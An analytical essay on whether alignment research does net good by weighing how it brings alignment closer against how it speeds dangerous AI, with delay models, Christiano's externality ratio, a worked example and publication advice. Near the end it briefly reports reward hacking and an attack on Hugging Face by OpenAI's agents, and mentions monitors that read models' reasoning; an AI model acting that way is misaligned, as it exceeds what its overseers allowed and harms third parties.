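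Carlsmith uses a lower figure of 0.1% a year for existential risks other than AI, rounded up from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 6% over a century. He adds that ordinary causes kill 0.75% of people each year, a rate that superintelligent AI might reduce. Delay is worthwhile if each year of it lowers the risk from misalignment by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which of these losses matters. He thinks that would be easy for at least the first few years, though he allows that AI itself may make pandemics more likely in the meantime.

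Bostrom gives ordinary deaths much more weight. He considers only people already alive and assumes that successful superintelligence would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only choice were between launching it now and never, launching would give them longer lives on average even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone. Since people can also delay the launch, he then asks how long they should wait.

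The answer follows from a rule that he credits to a 2021 model by Binder. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the chance of a safe launch is rising by the same percentage each year as the chance of dying of something else first. Suppose the AI risk starts at 50% and keeps halving at a steady rate, and that the benefits of success are so large that only the chance of reaching them matters. The best waiting times are:

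| Time for AI risk to halve | Other existential risks only (0.1% a year) | Ordinary deaths at Carlsmith's rate (0.75% a year) | Ordinary deaths at Bostrom's rate (2.5% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 years | 170 years | 15 years | No wait |
| 7 years | 39 years | 20 years | 9 years |
| 8 months | 6 years | 4 years | 3 years |

In the last column, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an earlier launch, as Bostrom found, because fast progress soon makes the risk acceptable and slow progress reduces it too little to justify the ordinary deaths that occur during the delay. The first column leaves out those deaths and represents the interests of humanity as a whole, including future generations. It supports much longer delays, although a calculation that holds other risks constant for 170 years is unreliable.

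Bostrom gets his 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years people have left on average. Carlsmith divides the roughly 60 million deaths a year by 8 billion people, which gives about 0.75%. Carlsmith's figure is better for a delay of a few years, because most people alive today are too young to face much risk of dying soon. Over a delay of several decades they would grow old, and Bostrom's figure would be closer.

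A delay can also change who controls AI. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares futures in which AI automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Leaving aside AI takeover, it values the 2035 future 30–50% more than the 2027 one, mainly because extreme concentration of power is less likely. It also values the 2035 future 55–90% more than the 2045 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045. These figures don't directly measure the effect of a deliberate delay. Automation might take until 2045 because AI is hard to improve, which would also make later progress slower and easier to manage. If people held back a technology that was ready in 2027, progress might be very fast once they stopped.

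### Whether growth gets people through the danger faster

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model, which he later developed with the economist Philip Trammell, offers another argument for speed. As Bostrom summarizes it, people are in a "time of perils", able to build extremely destructive technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth can shorten that period and improve the long-run chance of survival, even if it raises near-term risk.

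The benefit of moving faster depends on two assumptions. One is that people spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The other is that the risk each year depends on how advanced technology is, so the total risk grows for as long as people remain at a dangerous level. If getting through the dangerous stage takes 40 years, with a risk of 0.5% a year, the total risk is about 18%. At twice the speed it takes 20 years, and the total risk falls to about 10%.

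If the danger instead comes from the arrival of a technology, getting there sooner doesn't reduce it and leaves people less time to prepare. Superintelligent AI looks more like this case, at least if most of the risk comes when the first dangerous systems appear. The effect of wealth on safety spending is also slow. It might protect people over several decades, but it can't do much if dangerous AI is only a few years away. The model is therefore a better argument for general economic growth than for any particular advance in AI.

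For a single advance, these other dangers usually make little difference. Under the illustrative curve, bringing dangerous AI closer lowers the chance that alignment comes first at a rate of 5.9 percentage points a year. It also avoids other existential risks, at Carlsmith's 0.1% a year, but only in the 31% of futures where alignment is ready in time, so the benefit is about 0.03 points a year. Counting ordinary deaths, at 0.75% a year, would raise the benefit to about a quarter of a point. Including these dangers matters mainly to people who are confident that alignment will come first by a wide margin. If the curve had a mean of plus 10 years and a standard deviation of 3, a slightly earlier arrival would lower the chance that alignment comes first by only about 0.05 points a year and avoid 0.1 points of other existential risk, so it would make people safer.

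## Combining the estimates into one figure

Few people have tried to combine both effects of alignment research into a single number. In 2023 Rohin Shah asked Conjecture for equations and numbers to support *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, its warning against advancing capabilities. Conjecture answered that this wouldn't be a good use of its time, because nobody had a detailed enough model of progress. Christiano thought the argument needed numbers to be useful, so he supplied some in a comment. His is the best-known combined estimate, but it covers typical safety work, not any particular method.

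### Christiano's estimate for typical safety work

Christiano multiplied three quantities:

- *A* is the number of people working on existential safety (preventing catastrophes that could end humanity or ruin its future) as a share of all AI researchers. He guessed 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
- *B* is how much these people speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
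- *C* is the harm from speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

The product gives the harm from capabilities externalities as a share of the benefit from safety work:

externality ratio = *A* × *B* × *C*

Suppose *A* is 10%. In a year, safety researchers produce a year of safety progress. They also advance capabilities as much as 1% of all AI researchers would, which is about 3.7 days of progress. Each of those days does ten times as much harm as a day of safety progress does good, so the harm cancels about 37 days of safety progress, or 10% of the year's total. If *A* is 1%, the harm cancels 1% of the year's safety progress.

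*C* applies to a month of safety research, not to a month off the alignment date, so it is consistent with the differential, which gives a day on each side equal weight. Christiano treated safety research as about a tenth of everything that reduces the risk from AI, so a month of it achieves about as much as three days of everything together. An estimator who has already allowed for this in her alignment shift would count it twice by multiplying by *C*. Christiano thought *C* had been much lower in the past, when little useful preparation was under way, and he expected it to rise as the world responded to AI. If it has risen to 20, every ratio doubles.

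The calculation assumes that capabilities research is the only thing bringing dangerous AI closer, even though it treats safety research as only part of what makes people safer. Christiano corrected for this because he estimated that research accounts for less than 30% of progress toward dangerous AI. The correction lowers the range from 1–10% to about 0.3–3%, and his personal estimate was about 1%. If discoveries increase only with the square root of research effort, the harm falls by another half.

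Christiano also considered what would be lost by avoiding the side effects. If safety researchers ruled out 30% of their possible topics, they would crowd into the others and get less done there. He guessed that this would be at least two to four times as bad as scaling everything down. If scaling down means losing 30% of all safety output, the top of that range can't be literal, because four times 30% is more than 100%. But even a 30% loss is much larger than side effects worth 1%. Between two otherwise equally good topics, he would still choose the one with less effect on capabilities.

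The ratio doesn't apply to people who deliberately advance AI to make it safer. Christiano considered deliberate acceleration a much more important question than the side effects of safety research, and Conjecture replied that this was its main concern too.

### What critics and new workforce figures change

Better figures for *A* are available in 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, compared investment in safety roles at the leading companies to a rounding error. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 people working full time on safety among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. The 11,000 seems to include all staff, so the share among researchers is probably higher. Mentat also points out that the count comes without a definition of safety work.

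The share of published research is larger. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) describes a project that used a language model to classify papers at three leading machine-learning conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. These figures may overstate the share of people working on safety, since someone who writes one safety paper may spend the rest of the year on other things.

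A much wider definition of AI work gives a much smaller share. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. If 1,000 people worked full time on safety, they would equal 0.2% of that number. But many of the 519,000 probably adapt existing models for businesses and do little to bring dangerous AI closer, so 0.2% is likely too low.

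Since Christiano's *B* and *C* multiply to one, his ratio before corrections is simply *A*. Counts of 3.4% and 8.3% are both within his original range, so the new figures don't change his conclusion much. The dispute about *B* matters far more. He observed that other people in the safety community seemed to put it at about 100%, and often at about ten times that for the alignment work they considered good. The table uses a *C* of 10 and assumes that research accounts for 30% of progress toward dangerous AI:

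| Safety researchers as a share of the total (*A*) | Ratio if *B* is 10% | Ratio if *B* is 100% | Ratio if *B* is 1,000% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |
| 3.4% | 1% | 10% | 102% |
| 8.3% | 2.5% | 25% | 249% |
| 10% | 3% | 30% | 300% |

If *B* is above 100%, the side effects of safety work do more harm than the work does good. A *B* of 1,000% means that alignment researchers speed up capabilities ten times as much as they would if they were trying to. That is hard to believe of a whole field but could be true of a few ideas that many companies adopt, such as RLHF. Christiano helped develop RLHF, so he knows how such work spreads, but he also has a reason to prefer a low figure. He accepted that side effects would be worth thinking about at a *B* of 100% and a major consideration in choosing projects at 1,000%.

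Soares's objection lowers the benefit instead. If only a tenth of safety research speeds up the part that finishes last, the benefit falls to a tenth and the ratio of harm to benefit rises tenfold. With *A* at 3.4% and *B* at 100%, the ratio rises from 10% to 102%, so the harm slightly exceeds the benefit. At Christiano's *B* of 10%, it rises only from 1% to 10%. Critics therefore need both a high *B* and a narrow bottleneck to show that typical safety work does net harm. Christiano rejected the claim of a narrow bottleneck and thought Soares had given no real evidence that alignment is more serial than capabilities research.

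Christiano suspected that the most common objection was really that supposed safety progress doesn't make anyone safer. If it doesn't, the work is a waste of time even if it has no side effects, and critics would do better to argue about whether it helps.

### One method from start to finish

An average ratio can hide large differences between projects. If the average is 10% but a tenth of the work causes all the side effects, that tenth has a ratio of 100%. A researcher considering one method therefore has to estimate both shifts for that method.

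In an invented example, a group develops a training method that makes models follow their developers' intentions more reliably and, as a side effect, raises effective compute by 5%. Dangerous AI is five years away and alignment is eight, which matches the mean margin of minus 3 years in the illustrative curve.

Effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so the field would need this long to make the same gain:

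ln(1.05)/ln(15) = 0.018 years = 6.6 days

Other developers would find the improvement after a median of 2.9 years. About 30% of the head start therefore remains when dangerous AI arrives. The estimator assumes that the whole jump passes through, which is the top of the range from one half to one:

catastrophe shift = 6.6 days × 0.3 × 1 = 2.0 days

The method also does 1% of the work in one line of alignment research, which would take eight years. The estimator sees a 10% chance that this line finishes last and holds up everything else:

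alignment shift = 8 years × 1% × 10% = 2.9 days

The 1% counts only work that nobody else would have done in time. The estimator also assumes that the method works on dangerous AI. Both assumptions favour the method. The result, calculated before rounding, is:

differential = 2.9 days − 2.0 days ≈ +0.9 days

Multiplying this by the density of the margin at zero, about 0.059 per year, gives a rise of about 0.015 percentage points, or 1 in 6,600, in the chance that alignment comes first. The calculation weights every day equally, so it ignores any extra value that late years might have.

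In this example the catastrophe shift is 68% of the alignment shift, far above Christiano's 1–10% for typical safety work. The method would match his range if it raised effective compute by only 0.07–0.7%. The 5% gain in the example is large for a side effect, since it equals about 4% of the world's algorithmic progress in a year if algorithms become three times as efficient annually.

The alignment gain is just as unusual. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences since 2019. The researcher who compared alignment with steam engines guessed that 10–20% of the work is done. If that is right, and those papers did all of it, a method that did 1% of the remaining work would be worth roughly 100 to 200 of them. A paper with a hundredth of the method's influence on both alignment and catastrophe would change the margin by less than a quarter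 of an hour.

### How easily the sign changes

If persistence is 0.44 instead of 0.3, the two shifts are equal, and above 0.44 the method brings catastrophe closer faster than it brings alignment closer. With dangerous AI five years away, a persistence of 0.44 means others would take a median of about 4.2 years to find the improvement, compared with 2.9 years at 0.3. Nobody can predict the timing of a rediscovery precisely enough to tell these two apart.

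The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their original values. The ranges are judgements, but none is extreme:

| Input | Best guess | Range | Differential across the range (days) | Value at which the sign changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in effective compute | 5% | 2% to 10% | +2.1 to −0.9 | 7.5% |
| Yearly growth of effective compute | 15-fold | 7.5-fold to 50-fold | +0.3 to +1.6 | 6.2-fold |
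| Persistence of the capability gain | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.8 | +2.6 to −2.3 | 0.44 |
| Pass-through | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | +1.9 to +0.9 | None |
| Share of the alignment work done | 1% | 0.2% to 3% | −1.4 to +6.8 | 0.68% |
| Length of that work | 8 years | 4 to 20 years | −0.5 to +5.3 | 5.4 years |
| Chance that this work finishes last | 10% | 2% to 30% | −1.4 to +6.8 | 6.8% |
| Persistence of the alignment gain | 1 | 0.3 to 1 | −1.1 to +0.9 | 0.68 |

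Six of the eight inputs can each reverse the verdict on their own. Small errors in several inputs can also combine to erase the differential. It falls to zero if the method raises effective compute by 6% instead of 5% and the chance that its line of work finishes last is 8% instead of 10%.

Researchers have studied the growth of effective compute more than any other input, but it matters little here, because the sign is the same whether growth is 7.5-fold or 50-fold. The share of the work done and the chance that that work finishes last matter most, and there is almost no data on either. An estimator with a week to improve the calculation would do best to talk to people who know that line of alignment research.

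The last row shows the effect of treating the two sides differently. The example assumes that others would eventually find the efficiency gain but would never do the alignment work in time. If the alignment gain also has a persistence of 0.3, the alignment shift falls to 0.9 days and the differential becomes minus 1.1. Treating them differently may be justified, since far more people are looking for efficiency gains than for alignment methods, but the sign of the differential depends on it.

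### Running the calculation thousands of times

All the inputs are uncertain at once, so testing them one by one doesn't show the full range of results. A simulation, often called the Monte Carlo method, does this in four steps:

1. Give each input a probability distribution instead of a single value.
2. Draw one value at random for every input and calculate the two shifts.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times.
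4. Average the differentials from all the runs and multiply by the density of the margin at zero.

Unlike the other inputs, the 10% chance describes an event. In each run, the method's line of work either finishes last or doesn't. If all the other inputs stay at their best guesses, nine runs in ten give a differential of minus 2.0 days, because the method speeds up AI without bringing the alignment date closer. The remaining runs give plus 27.2 days. The average is plus 0.9 days, but the method will probably do slight harm, with a small chance of a much larger benefit.

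For shifts this small, the method should be judged by the average, because the change in the chance that alignment comes first is proportional to it. Counting how many runs came out positive would lead to rejecting the method, but the average alone doesn't show how often it does harm. A report of the result should therefore give both the average and the share of runs that came out positive.

Now suppose the estimator could also be wrong by a factor of four in either direction about two other inputs. She is 80% confident that the method does between 0.25% and 4% of the work in its line of research, and equally confident that the capability gain is worth between 1.6 and 26 days before persistence. If both inputs follow lognormal distributions, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed, the average differential rises to plus 1.7 days. About one run in ten is positive, as before.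 With 10,000 runs, random variation would typically move the average by about 0.3 days, so she could be fairly sure that the average is positive if her distributions were right.

Simulating the two dates themselves and counting how often alignment comes first, with and without the method, needs far more runs. In the original example, the method changes the order of the dates in about 7 runs out of 10,000, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. The expected net gain is only 1.5 runs per 10,000, and random variation in it is typically nearly twice as large. Reducing the typical error to a tenth of the effect would take about three million runs, provided she uses the same random draws with and without the method. With separate draws, she would need nearly two billion runs for each case.

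### Why multiplying best guesses can mislead

Making the two inputs more uncertain raised the average from 0.9 to 1.7 days, although the best guesses stayed the same. The average rose because the distributions are skewed. If an input's median is 1%, the true value can be at most one percentage point lower, but it can be several points higher. With uncertainty of a factor of four either way, the average of a lognormal distribution is about 1.8 times its median.

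This effect can change the sign of the differential. If only the capability gain is that uncertain, its average rises from 6.6 days to 11.8 and the differential falls to minus 0.6 days. If instead only the share of alignment work is that uncertain, the differential rises to plus 3.3 days. Multiplying the middle values would give plus 0.9 days in both cases.

She can avoid this error without a simulation by multiplying averages instead of middle values, as long as the inputs are independent. But the average may depend heavily on outcomes she has hardly thought about. Suppose she could be wrong about the share of alignment work by a factor of ten either way. The average share is then 4.4%, even with values capped at 100%, and the alignment shift rises from 2.9 days to nearly 13. Her method now looks much better because she knows less about alignment. She can catch this by checking the average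 against a limit, since the shares of all methods can't add up to more than 100%. If she expects 50 methods that look as promising as hers in the same line of research, their average share can't be more than 2%.

Correlated inputs cause a separate problem. Large efficiency gains often come from unusual ideas, which other people take longer to find. Suppose the method is equally likely to contain an obvious trick, with a 1% gain and a persistence of 0.05, or an unusual idea, with a 9% gain and a persistence of 0.55. The averages are still 5% and 0.3, but the catastrophe shift is almost zero in the first case and 6.4 days in the second, for an average of 3.2 days instead of 2.0. The differential is then minus 0.3 days. In a simulation, she should first draw the type of idea, and then draw a gain and a persistence for that type.

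The two shifts can also depend on each other. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a model in which a laboratory responds to better safety by choosing a more capable system. This response can cancel part or all of the benefit of safety work, or even outweigh it. Suppose developers deploy dangerous AI half a day earlier for each day that the method in the example brings alignment closer. The catastrophe shift then grows by an average of 1.5 days, and the differential becomes minus 0.5 days. At about a third of a day earlier for each day, the net benefit would be zero.

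The density rule requires the differential in a close race, but the example puts dangerous AI five years away and alignment eight, so alignment arrives three years late. If the race is close because alignment takes only five years, completing 1% of the work saves less time, and the differential is minus 0.1 days. If it is close because dangerous AI takes eight years, others have longer to find the efficiency gain, so its persistence falls to 0.15 and the differential rises to about plus 2 days. A simulation can allow for this by drawing the two dates first, working out the other inputs from them, and averaging the differential only over runs in which the dates fall within, say, six months of each other.

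## Why estimates for a single advance are unreliable, and how to decide with them

Nobody can check whether the training method in the worked example added 0.9 days to the margin, because that would require knowing when dangerous AI and adequate alignment would have arrived without it. An estimator can do the arithmetic correctly and never learn that one of her inputs was badly wrong, but she still has to decide whether to do the research and whether to publish it.

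### The chain-of-thought dispute

People disagree even about past advances, which ought to be easier to judge than future ones. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* traces chain-of-thought prompting to July 2020. GPT-3 failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication. Early users, including players of the game AI Dungeon, found that it could often succeed if they wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character solved the problem step by step. GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the trick widely, and several other groups later rediscovered it.

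Conjecture thought the trick's slow spread had drastically slowed AI progress, while Christiano thought it had made almost no difference. Conjecture pointed out that once the trick was well known, companies trained models such as Google's PaLM to use it, and that more impressive models then attracted money and attention. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano noted that people had found the trick independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before training GPT-3. He thought it spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and the trick didn't yet work very well.

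The arithmetic of the technique supports Christiano on timing. As Gwern explains, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves a five-step problem about 59% of the time, and one that is right 99% of the time at each step solves it 95% of the time. At 60% a step, a model solves it only 8% of the time, so a weak model gains little from writing out its reasoning. But Gwern also credits training on this kind of reasoning with large gains in capability by 2023, which supports Conjecture's view that the technique was important.

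The two sides agree on most of what happened but disagree about what developers would have done if they had known sooner, which no historical record can settle. Earlier publicity should have had almost no direct effect on when dangerous AI arrives, because developers had the technique years before they could need it for a dangerous system. Conjecture's case therefore depends on follow-on effects. Suppose earlier publicity would have raised investment in AI by 5% for two years, and investment accounts for a third of progress. That would have brought dangerous AI about 12 days closer. If investors would have ignored a trick that barely worked, the publicity would not have brought it any closer.

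Even the sign is unclear, because written reasoning has since become useful for safety. According to Stanford AI Lab, developers use a second model to read the first one's reasoning and flag signs of unsafe behaviour. A research agenda on this topic, with 41 authors, came out four months after the first paper to mention it. In 2020, an estimator would almost certainly have said that a trick for doing multiplication would bring alignment no closer.

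### A shift of days in a date that moves by years

The effect of one advance is tiny compared with the uncertainty about when dangerous AI will arrive. A well-known forecasting model predicted very powerful AI in the 2050s, while Shah and colleagues find it plausible by 2030. In one update, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast date for the full automation of coding later by three to five years.

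This doesn't automatically spoil an estimate, since the date drops out of the formula that converts a gain in effective compute into days. But the date comes back through persistence, because a later date gives other people longer to find the same thing. In the worked example, others would find the efficiency gain after a median of 2.9 years. Keeping the alignment shift at 2.9 days and changing only the arrival of dangerous AI gives these results:

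| Dangerous AI arrives in | Persistence | Catastrophe shift | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 62% | 4.1 days | −1.2 days |
| 5 years | 30% | 2.0 days | +0.9 days |
| 10 years | 9% | 0.6 days | +2.3 days |
| 20 years | 0.8% | About an hour | +2.9 days |

The estimate changes sign at about 3.4 years, so someone who shortens her forecast from five years to two would reverse her judgment of the method without learning anything new about it.

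Measures of how much AI speeds up research cause similar problems. Anthropic's staff reported 4-fold and then 12-fold gains in productivity, but METR found that the company's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast. These figures can all be correct, because a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But they lead to very different forecasts, and METR's figure covers capabilities, not alignment research.

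In the worked example, if capabilities research goes 1.9 times as fast and alignment research doesn't speed up, the catastrophe shift falls to about 1.0 day and the differential rises to plus 1.9 days. If alignment research also goes four times as fast and persistence stays the same, the alignment shift falls to 0.7 days and the differential becomes minus 0.3 days. Faster alignment research makes the method less valuable because other people would have needed less time to do the same work.

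### Rare large effects and hidden results

A few advances may account for most of the progress. Suppose the effects of research papers follow a lognormal distribution, and 80% of papers have effects within a factor of ten of the median. The top 1% of papers then produce about 30% of the total effect, and the top 10% produce about 70%. Half of all papers have less than a fifth of the average effect. The average effect of past papers would therefore be much too high an estimate for most new papers and far too low for the few that matter most.

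The history of algorithms fits this pattern fairly well, since much of the measured progress comes from a few innovations such as the Transformer. Such innovations are hard to recognize in advance, and most new ideas in machine learning fail.

Secrecy makes these estimates less reliable. A player who discovered chain-of-thought prompting in 2020 could not have known that people at OpenAI had already discussed it. Outsiders are therefore likely to overestimate how long a method would have stayed undiscovered. Insiders know more, but they often can't show their evidence, as in METR's study of Anthropic.

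### Reasons to favour one's own work

Conjecture warned that investment, publications, prestige and the excitement of beating benchmarks all reward capabilities research. People will therefore find plausible justifications for it faster than they find the counterarguments.

Rohin Shah said this didn't match his experience at an academic alignment centre or at DeepMind. He thought many alignment researchers felt uneasy about contributing to a problem that could end humanity, and that their colleagues respected safety work more than capabilities work. Bias can also push forecasts earlier or later. One critic suspected that social pressure had made the 2050s forecast later, but couldn't prove it. Another commenter had previously thought that people forecast early dates because they want to live to see AGI.

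Christiano accepted that his arguments for sharing information might look suspicious, because they all supported the same conclusion. He had helped start ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and later became METR. He said he had supported the group because he already thought its work was clearly beneficial, so he hadn't invented the arguments afterwards.

This is a fair reply to a charge of rationalization, but a sincere researcher can still overestimate the projects she chooses. Suppose she compares ten projects whose true differentials average zero, with a standard deviation of one day, and her estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of two days. If she picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 3.4 days, but the project's true differential will average only 0.7 days. She tends to pick a project that her errors made look better than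 it is, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. She should therefore reduce the estimate before acting on it.

### What can still be estimated

Because of these problems, estimators can't give a precise figure for a single advance, and often can't tell whether its net effect is good or bad. They can still put bounds on the effect. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 5% gain can't directly bring dangerous AI more than 6.6 days closer. At the slowest growth rate in the studies that Ho reviewed, the limit is about 10 days. Estimators can calculate this limit without predicting who else would have found the method, but it doesn't hold if the advance attracts a lot of new investment.

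On the alignment side, if the method does 1% of an eight-year line of alignment work, it can bring alignment at most 29 days closer. Under the illustrative curve for the margin, the method therefore changes the chance that alignment comes first by between minus 0.1 and plus 0.5 percentage points. This range is wide, but it rules out a large effect in either direction.

Comparisons between similar projects are more reliable than the individual estimates, because errors in the assumed date of dangerous AI or growth rate of effective compute affect both estimates in the same way. For example, if two methods do the same alignment work and their gains are equally easy for others to find, a method that raises effective compute by 0.5% is better than one that raises it by 5%, whatever the date or growth rate. The errors cancel less completely when a researcher compares an experimental method with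 a theoretical one, because the answer then depends on which kind of alignment work finishes last.

Rough estimates can also identify unusually large effects. In the debate on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano and Habryka disagreed a great deal about ChatGPT, but both put its effect at weeks, far larger than a typical paper's could be.

Estimates for different kinds of progress also have to be consistent with each other. For language model agents, Christiano again guessed that half of any time lost now would be regained later. He pointed out that the fraction regained must average zero across all kinds of progress, since speeding up everything by a day brings dangerous AI exactly one day closer. He expected it to be positive for most software and negative for computer chips. Anyone who claims that the fraction is large for their own field should be able to name other fields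 where it is negative.

### How strong the case should be

Conjecture thinks the case for advancing capabilities should be overwhelming before anyone does it. It compares such work to stealing, which people might accept in extreme circumstances, but only with very good evidence. One group can also advance capabilities without the others' agreement, so the most optimistic group may go ahead even if most people think it shouldn't.

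The rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as "overwhelming". If it means 95% confidence that the differential is positive, the training method fails, because its differential is positive in only about one in ten simulated runs. Most theoretical work with even a slight effect on capabilities would also fail, since any one theory of alignment will probably not apply to dangerous AI. A rule that requires a likely benefit rejects projects with a small chance of a large benefit, even when their average effect is good.

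A more workable version compares average benefit with average harm and requires a margin of safety. The next table applies several thresholds to the training method and to two of Christiano's guesses:

| Benefit required | Training method (about 1.5 times the harm) | Sharing test results (5–10 times) | Typical safety work (10–100 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than the harm | Accept | Accept | Accept |
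| Twice the harm | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 20 times the harm | Reject | Reject | Depends on the estimate |

A threshold of two or three seems reasonable for safety work with a modest side effect, because it allows for some bias without blocking most of the field. Deliberate acceleration should have a higher threshold, because the harm is more certain and the people proposing it often have more to gain.

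A burden of proof makes less sense when both choices are risky. Christiano argued that withholding information about what AI models can do might also lead to catastrophe. He concluded that there was no safe default and people should use their best estimates. Shah similarly asked critics to argue that the harm was larger than the benefit, instead of talking about extra scrutiny.

Asking other people is another safeguard. In 2023 a large funder planned to pay for better measurements of what language models can do. The grantmaker in charge expected this to speed up AI but thought the benefits would outweigh that. She asked 47 senior people in AI safety whether she was wrong, and 30 replied. Twenty-five were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, and four had no idea. Soares was one of the four, partly because he thought the tests might give people a false sense of security.

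Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, opponents would have made up only 18 of the 47. But a critic pointed out that the grantmaker had chosen the respondents, had a lot of influence over funding in their field and had told them that she wanted to launch the programme. The survey also wasn't anonymous. An independent person should have run it.

### When small accelerations add up

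Conjecture also worries that individually small accelerations add up, and a simple model shows when this worry is justified. Suppose ten teams are equally likely to find an efficiency gain, and together they would take 12 months on average. If one team stops looking, the other nine take about 13.3 months, so the team delays the discovery by 1.3 months. If five teams stop, the other five take 24 months, a delay of 12 months. Adding up the five teams' separate estimates would give only 6.7 months.

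Conjecture is therefore right that individual estimates can understate what a shared policy would achieve. But adding researchers also multiplies the benefit of their safety work, so a larger total harm doesn't by itself make the work bad.

Christiano objected to broad restraint because he thought ruling out some topics would reduce the field's output at least twice as much as cutting all safety work by the same share. Avoiding 30% of topics would then reduce output by at least 60%. That loss would outweigh the benefit even if the harm from side effects equaled 10% of the value of safety work, and he estimated it at only about 1%.

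A narrower rule can pass the same test. If the worst 3% of topics caused nearly all of a 10% side effect, banning them would reduce output by about 6% and avoid nearly 10% in side effects. A ban covering 10% of topics would fail because it would reduce output by 20%. A field that wants to restrict research should therefore look for the few topics with exceptional effects on capabilities, such as large efficiency gains, and restrict only those.

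Restraint can also leave researchers less skilled. In a discussion of Soares's note, one person argued that a student who avoids every promising capabilities idea will understand AI less well and barely delay its development. Another replied that even a small effect is either good or bad, and that students can learn by reproducing existing results. They compromised on trying ideas freely and keeping quiet about any that turn out to be dangerous.

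### What to publish, and when

Soares advised care with both unusual and mainstream research. Unusual work is less likely to bring dangerous AI closer, but could bring it much closer if the work succeeds. Mainstream work is more likely to have some effect, but others will probably have the same idea within months or years.

Suppose a mainstream project has a 30% chance of raising effective compute by 2%, with a persistence of 0.1. Its average catastrophe shift is about two hours. Now suppose an unusual project has a 1% chance of doubling effective compute, with a persistence of 0.8. Its average shift is about 18 hours, although it will almost certainly do no harm.

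This is a good reason to decide about publication after seeing the result. The unusual group could publish in the 99% of cases where nothing dangerous happens and withhold the result otherwise. That would avoid most of the harm without giving up the research, provided the group recognizes the danger and can keep the result secret. Withholding a result is easier for an independent researcher than for a student who has to publish to get a job.

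Some organizations already withhold results. Conjecture has a policy on information that could speed up AI. By 2023, Anthropic had said that it rarely published capabilities research, to avoid speeding up AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested that the industry might have to stop publishing openly.

A company can still use a method it keeps secret, so if the leading company discovers one worth 25 days, dangerous AI may still arrive up to 25 days sooner. Secrecy slows rivals, which could help if it reduces pressure on the leader, but it also prevents outside alignment researchers from learning about the method.

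Publishing in stages gives people time to look for misuse, but it does little about the catastrophe shift when dangerous AI is five years away. OpenAI, for example, released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, from a small version in February to the full model in November. After a delay like that, other developers would still have more than four years to adopt the method. The delay would postpone only follow-on effects, such as extra investment or further discoveries.

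It can be better to publish the alignment result and leave out the part that improves efficiency. If the group in the worked example did this successfully, the catastrophe shift would fall from 2.0 days to zero. Other researchers might find the alignment result harder to use, but the omission would still improve the differential if at least a third of the 2.9-day alignment shift remained.

Test results should be treated differently from methods. When ARC Evals published a description of its work on GPT-4 and Claude in August 2023, it left out transcripts, specifics of the agents it had built and a detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano thought it should eventually share much more. He argued that developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and that governments respond to evidence of dangerous capabilities. The people advancing AI fastest already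 know the models well, so they would learn the least from publication.

He acknowledged that his claim that the benefits are 5 to 10 times the harms was a wild guess. He also thought that a realistic improvement in people's understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. A cut of only a hundredth in the 69% chance that alignment comes late would offset about six weeks of acceleration under the illustrative curve. One set of test results would provide only a small part of that improvement, but it would probably also bring dangerous AI closer by much less than six weeks.

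The case for sharing information is weaker when it would also help competitors. One proposal would make companies share internal measurements and give outsiders access to their models. A critic expected this to speed up rivals a lot, because they could see which research worked, use the evidence to raise money, and train their own models on the outputs. A reasonable policy would be to publish what a model can do but withhold how the developer achieved it, unless alignment researchers need those details.

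### A checklist for one advance

People can check some of the claims behind an estimate, even though nobody can check the differential itself. Christiano expected language model agents to be unusually safe because they work in steps that people can understand. He thought they might become as useful as people before they showed any serious reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in how they are scored. A commenter on *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* expected developers to rely more on reinforcement learning over whole tasks, and suggested a bet. The large reinforcement learning runs of 2026 fit the commenter's prediction, and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that July is evidence against Christiano's optimism.

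Before starting a project, a researcher can make her own estimate easier to check:

1. **Record the counterfactual.** She should write down who else might get the same result and when, and use the same assumptions for both shifts.
2. **Give ranges.** Each input needs a low and a high value as well as a best guess. The result should include the average differential and the chance that it is positive.
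3. **Say what would change the decision.** In the worked example, the sign changes if the gain in effective compute exceeds 7.5%. The group could agree in advance to withhold the efficiency details if its tests show a gain above that.
4. **Get an outside review.** The reviewer should have nothing to gain from the project and should estimate the main inputs before seeing the researcher's figures.
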